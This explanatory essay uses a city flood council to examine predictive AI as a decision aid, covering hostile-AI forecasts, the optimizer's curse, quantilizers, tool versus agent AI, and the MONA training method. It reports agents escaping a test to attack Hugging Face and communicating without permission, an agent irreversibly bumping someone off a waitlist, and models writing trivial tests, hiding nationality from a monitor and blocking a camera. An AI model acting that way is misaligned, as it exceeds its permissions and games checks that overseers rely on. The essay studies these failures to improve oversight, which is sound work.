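Suppose the council asks for a 2036 report on how the city ended flooding for good at a tenth of the usual cost. The model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would fake any evidence the council asks about. If the chance that honest people would write such a report is 1 in 100, the model should put the probability that the hostile AI wrote it at about 9%. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability should be about 91%.

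Hubinger and colleagues discuss eight precautions and consider none of them sufficient. Several aim to make it more likely that the predicted text has a human author. The council could ask only about the near future, or about a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a hostile AI that already exists could fake evidence of the disaster, so these conditions can't reduce the risk below the chance that such an AI exists now. Training only on older data and asking about the past lowers that chance, but the model then learns nothing from recent data. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model never predicts any. This fails if they miss some, or if a hostile AI gets people to write what it wants.

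The council could also take precautions that allow for the possibility that an AI is the author. It could specify a world in which developers build AI by safer methods, but it would need to know which methods are safer. It could accept only proofs that a computer can check, but hardly any useful advice takes that form. It could ask the model which questions are safe, but it would then have to trust the author of that answer. It could also break a large request into many modest ones, so that each is plausible. But if each answer independently has a probability *p* of having a hostile author, the council should expect to receive such an answer after about 1/*p* requests.

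The remaining precaution is to ask only for what capable people could produce. This suits the council well, because "the city builds plan A" is an ordinary event and a single probability gives a hostile author little room to persuade anyone, although the number could still be wrong. The danger is much greater when models are asked to predict advanced research, which is the use Hubinger and colleagues have in mind. They admit that without good precautions the method is safe only in a world where hostile AI was already unlikely.

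### A predictor that suspects a simulation

A predictor might also treat its data as coming from a simulation, and forecast that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change what happens in it. Hubinger and colleagues call this *anthropic capture*. A hostile future AI could run many simulations of the predictor to influence its forecasts. The predictor might assign a high probability to being in a simulation from the outset, or only when people ask about something very improbable.

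Careful questions don't solve this, because anything the council specifies could also happen in a simulation. Whether simulations affect the forecast depends largely on what the model has learned to treat as its "camera", the process that collects its data. If that is one particular physical process, simulated cameras don't matter, but if it is any process that could have produced the data, simulations are included. Hubinger and colleagues hope for the first kind of model but know of no training method that ensures it, and they think real confidence would require tools for inspecting the model's internals.

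This is the most speculative hazard in the section, and the council has little reason to worry about it with present models. Researchers are already concerned about a milder, related problem, which is that a model may suspect it is being tested. A model that mistook the council's question for a test might forecast what whoever wrote the test would want to happen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses activation oracles to examine whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use. The researchers ask the oracle the question with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

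### Forecasts too large to read

Even a forecast about real floods, by a predictor with no odd beliefs, may be too big to use. If the council cares about twelve yes-or-no matters, such as whether the budget holds and whether the old quarter survives, the full forecast for each plan has 4,096 entries, one for each combination of answers. Somebody has to summarise it, and how they do so can determine which plan the council chooses. Suppose the forecasts for the two plans are as follows.

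| Outcome | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Dry centre | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Flood without deaths | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Deadly flood | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Plan A looks twice as good when a summary groups the outcomes into "dry" and "flooded", but thirty times as dangerous when the summary groups them into "deadly" and "not deadly". Both summaries are accurate, so a scoring rule for probabilities gives no reason to prefer either.

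This adds to Oesterheld's worry about plans whose forecasts merely look good. People choose the plans that look good in whatever format they see, and a capable system could exploit their systematic mistakes about risk. Oesterheld would therefore prefer that people rate a single outcome after it has happened.

Hudson replies that a person who compares forecasts isn't pushing towards any particular target, and so has no special tendency to overlook bad outcomes. By contrast, a system that maximises a formula for human values will tend to exploit whatever the formula leaves out. Hudson acknowledges that this reply doesn't address latent knowledge. The reply also gives no reason to prefer Hudson's scheme to Oesterheld's, since the council can choose among full forecasts under either.

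Rating outcomes afterwards gives limited protection, because a fake diamond fools the person who rates the result just as it fools the person who reads the forecast. The pull towards good-looking forecasts should be weak when the council has drawn up only two plans itself, and stronger when a system searches through many.

Hudson's answer to the problem of size is a kind of debate in which two AIs take turns grouping the outcomes. The aim is to use as few groups as possible without hiding anything that would change the choice. One AI might start with "dry" and "flooded". Its opponent then splits the floods into deadly and harmless ones, and the council switches to plan B. Ideally, the first AI would foresee this and start with "deadly" and "not deadly". The council would then choose plan B straight away, and no further split would change its mind. The second opinion mechanism, which penalizes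 a summary that hides something decisive, is a detailed version of this idea.

Such a debate should be easier to judge than an ordinary one. The forecast is already fixed and both AIs have to group the same numbers, so neither can invent evidence, and they compete only over which true facts about the forecast to reveal. Hudson thinks the AIs that do the grouping should be separate from the predictors, because a predictor that also had to win the debate might adjust its forecast to help itself win.

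The method assumes that more detail improves the council's judgment. An AI could split off a vivid disaster with a probability of one in a thousand, and the council might abandon a good plan out of fright. The opening AI would then lose points for an adequate summary. Splitting also can't separate outcomes that the forecast doesn't distinguish. If the predictor forecasts camera footage, the real diamond and the fake stay in the same group.

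## How much control the human's choice gives

So far the council has chosen between two plans that it drew up itself. Suppose another plan would succeed with probability 0.8, but nobody proposes it. Even if the council hears honest forecasts, understands them and freely chooses plan A, the city centre is far more likely to flood than it would be under the plan nobody proposed.

### Who writes the list

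Whoever proposes the candidate actions can largely determine which one is chosen, even if every forecast is accurate. A contractor who wants to build plan B can get it chosen by listing it next to two worse plans. An AI that proposes options has the same power. If its developers rewarded it when people approved its proposals, it will tend to propose plans whose forecasts appeal to a council. Some of these plans will be good, but others will appeal only because the forecast leaves out something the council would object to.

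Even an AI that searches honestly for the best plan may propose one that gives it more power. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself. The top option might therefore be to let the AI run the floodgates and the maintenance budget. The council could refuse, but it would then have to choose an option with a worse forecast.

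The council can weaken the proposer's influence by letting other people or AI systems add to the list. But forecasts contain errors, and the more plans the council compares, the more likely it is to pick one because of an error. If the forecasts were exact, a longer list could only help, because the council would switch only to a plan it preferred.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect. Suppose every plan on the list is equally good, and each forecast is right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The council picks the plan with the highest forecast, which is the one with the largest upward error, so the forecast for the chosen plan is usually too high.

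Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as σ × *m*, where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors and *m* is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per option. The table applies this formula to plans that each have a 0.25 chance of success, with σ = 0.05.

| Number of plans | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Average forecast for the best-looking plan |
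|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.41 |

With 1,000 plans, the council could reject a well-studied alternative with a 0.35 chance of success and build something with a 0.25 chance.

The curse is weaker when the plans differ in quality, because a plan that is far better than the others doesn't need a lucky error to be chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance equals the standard deviation of the errors, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three times that distance, the overestimate is 0.07. These figures come from their 2007 *Correction*, because a simulation error in the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

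Even when the council considers only one plan, the prediction can mislead it if the plan must meet a threshold to be approved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep those that measure as improvements. Suppose a change does harm of size *e*, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of *e*. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement will overstate its value by about 1.53*e* on average. The bias is therefore worse when most proposals are harmful.

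### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with what the council would have expected beforehand:

adjusted forecast = α × forecast + (1 − α) × prior expectation,

where α = 1 / (1 + *r*²), and *r* is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true values. The less reliable the forecasts are, the more the formula pulls them back.

Suppose flood schemes on this river succeed about 25% of the time. The forecast is 0.45 for a conventional wall and 0.65 for a novel system of underground tanks. Engineers know walls well, so *r* is 0.5 and α is 0.8 for the wall. For the tanks, *r* is 2 and α is 0.2. The adjusted forecasts are 0.41 for the wall and 0.33 for the tanks, so the council should build the wall.

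In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this kind of choice with 30 charitable programmes. All of them drew their true effects from the same distribution, but half had estimates with errors four times as large. Without correction, one of these uncertain programmes ranked first 93% of the time, and ignoring them saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing by the uncorrected estimates. With the correction, a well-understood programme ranked first 90% of the time, and overall results were better than from using the uncorrected estimates or ignoring the uncertain programmes.

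When all the forecasts are equally reliable and share a prior, the correction doesn't change their order. The council can still use it to judge what to expect from the top-ranked option, and so whether to build anything at all. If a predictor reported exact Bayesian probabilities, which is the goal for Scientist AI, its forecasts would already include the correction.

Anyone else has to guess the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors, because they see only the estimates. As titotal points out, plans may also share sources of error, which weakens the curse and makes the formula overcorrect. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the curse is stronger. A bad guess about any of this can make the adjusted forecasts worse than the originals.

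### When the errors are not random

Shrinking works on random errors. But a predictor may make the same mistake whenever a plan has a certain feature, and a search through many plans will tend to find ones with that feature.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the effect can be. They simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work, but made every assignment no better than a random one. They then applied a published method to the simulation. It predicts each person's chance of employment in each city, picks the assignment with the best predictions, and uses predictions again to estimate the gain. The estimated gains were around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22–75%.

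Choosing the assignment with one model and evaluating it with a second model trained on separate data removes errors due to chance, because the two models don't share them. But if both models oversimplify the world in the same way, both will overrate the same assignments. Bastani and colleagues prove that the resulting false gain can be arbitrarily large, even if past assignments were random and the models are accurate and well calibrated on past data. A model can be accurate on ordinary decisions but wrong about the unusual ones that a search picks out.

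Bastani and colleagues surveyed 55 papers from one management journal and found that all but two had estimated gains from a model's predictions. The standard alternative uses only past cases in which a random assignment matched the new policy, and divides each result by the probability of that assignment. The same weighting gives a lone predictor an incentive to report accurately when a lottery chooses the action, and it has the same weakness there, because rare actions get huge weights. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams produced new estimates without relying on a model, and these showed gains. Matching by forecast can therefore produce gains, even though the forecasts are a poor guide to their size.

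A council that consults many advisers may still get biased advice if the advisers tend to share the same biases. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. The group's random error falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so its answers look much more consistent but are almost as biased. Twelve copies of one model would be an extreme case of shared bias.

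### Choosing at random among good options

Another remedy is to choose at random among the better-looking options instead of always taking the best-looking one. *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A *quantilizer* takes a range of ordinary actions, such as plans that human engineers might draw up, ranks them by forecast, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The expected hidden harm is then at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the council picked an ordinary plan at random.

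Suppose engineers draw up 1,000 plans, and one has a flaw that would burst a dam but gives the plan the best forecast. A council that takes the best-looking plan will certainly build it. If the council picks at random from the top 10, the chance of building it is 1 in 10, and if it picks from the top 100, the chance is 1 in 100. But picking at random also means the council usually gets a plan that is good but not the best.

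The guarantee depends on where the plans came from, so random choice protects a council best when people write the list. If an AI trained for approval wrote the plans and 100 had such a flaw, every plan in the top tenth could be disastrous. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, also finds that randomising makes an agent more robust, but that the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward situations are.

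### What a human check adds

People are supposed to catch the errors that remain. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes chess's long record of humans deciding with AI advice. In "advanced chess", each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players did well by picking among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

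As an AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from raising the success rate to lowering it. Suppose an AI recommends one of two plans, and a reviewer switches to the other plan in half the cases where the AI is wrong but also in a tenth of the cases where it is right. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the review raises the success rate to 78%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the review lowers it to 86%. The review lowers the success rate whenever the AI is right more than about 83% of the time.

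This counts all mistakes equally, but a council may care mostly about rare disasters. A reviewer who lowers the average slightly but stops a plan that would burst a dam could be worth having. Reviewers may not stop such plans, though, because people check less as they come to trust a system. Gwern's examples are drivers who follow their navigation software without thinking and drone operators whose approval is becoming a formality.

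These examples are not controlled experiments, so they don't show how often people follow wrong advice. An experiment on the council's problem would need to compare engineers alone, the AI alone, and engineers with the AI. It would also need to include some deliberately wrong forecasts, because an accurate AI makes too few mistakes to test whether anyone would notice them.

### Tool AI and agent AI

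Even if human choice is a useful safeguard, people may not keep it. The best-known defence of the arrangement is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His example of an alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can reject that route, and the software has no reason to trick anyone.

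In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. He observed that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. He expected the same of advanced AI, and thought it would be extremely useful as a tool and far safer than as an agent.

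He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore any theory of safe agents, so stopping them would require security measures.

The council's predictor is more restricted than Karnofsky's tool because it doesn't rank the options. But whether he is right that a tool has no reason to deceive depends on how developers made the tool. Nobody trained Google Maps by rewarding it for what its users did next. A neural network that developers select for its record on real decisions could learn to steer those decisions, even if it only displays text.

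Gwern replies that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of which is economic. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, the human becomes the bottleneck, and a firm that removes the human outcompetes firms that keep one. Users also generally want results rather than advice, such as being taken to their destination rather than told the route.

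The other reason is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments, and decide how long to think about a question. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only communicating. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when action helps.

The strength of the economic argument for removing the human depends on the decision. If a council spends three months of a six-year scheme deliberating, removing the council would save about 4% of the time. The argument from capability is not about safety, and Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of disasters may slow the move to AI systems that act without a human's choice.

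By 2026, Gwern's prediction had largely come true. *AI Safety* describes a shift from chatbots that answer questions to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says this happened because users wanted agents and building them made business sense. Developers did not treat tools as the default, contrary to what Karnofsky had expected.

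His safety argument has held up better. *AI Safety* describes a man who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on a gym class waiting list. The agent found that the booking system didn't check permissions, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A tool would have shown him the option, and he could have said no.

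Having people in charge did not prevent a much larger incident. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents taking a cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating without permission in May but hadn't recognised the wider risk. People who supervise a system may have little control over it if it acts faster than they can interpret what they see.

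### Using forecasts to approve an agent's actions

A compromise is to let an agent act but use forecasts to restrict it. The Scientist AI guardrail does this by blocking actions that would raise the risk of harm too much. *AI Safety* adds the intermediate options of requiring more checks, requesting a new plan or referring the decision to a person. People then see only the difficult cases, which reduces the delay that Gwern describes.

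The optimizer's curse also applies when an agent keeps proposing plans until one passes the guardrail, because the agent is then searching for the guardrail's errors, even if unintentionally. If each version of a harmful plan had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes would be about 63%. The software should therefore limit attempts or treat repeated refusals as a warning.

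Forecasts could also help train the agent. Hudson imagines a system that generates possible actions much as a language model generates possible continuations of a text. Only one of these actions can be taken, so a predictor forecasts the result of each, a reward model rates the forecasts, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. This keeps the agent from learning by trial and error in the real city. But training also searches for highly rated actions, so the agent will learn to propose actions that the predictor systematically overrates.

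### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind test a training method that uses an overseer's foresight in place of real later outcomes. Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent's action for everything that follows from it, so the agent can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later trick possible. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

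Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests, so its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

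In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the task so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

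The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

Both kinds of training used the same feedback, so MONA did not need an overseer who could recognise the tricks. But the approval must not depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each loan application and used the resulting score as the approval, the agent again learned to hide nationality in a way that the frozen model would pick up.

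A predictor used as the overseer would count a successful trick as a success if it accurately forecast the final score, just as the frozen model did. Having it forecast the events themselves and letting people judge those would be safer. But an outcome that would fool people afterwards, like the fake diamond, would also fool them in the forecast.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the expected answers. An agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, and asking it to explain the action may help it do so. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step only as large as people can reliably evaluate.

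The drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies if the overseer can't see that they're good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. They think this drawback is too serious for current systems and recommend MONA only for much more capable ones. An agent can sometimes look slightly further ahead without learning to cheat. In the camera game, when the approval was unreliable, an agent that looked only one step ahead could fail the task, one that looked a little further solved it honestly, and one that looked further still learned to block the camera.
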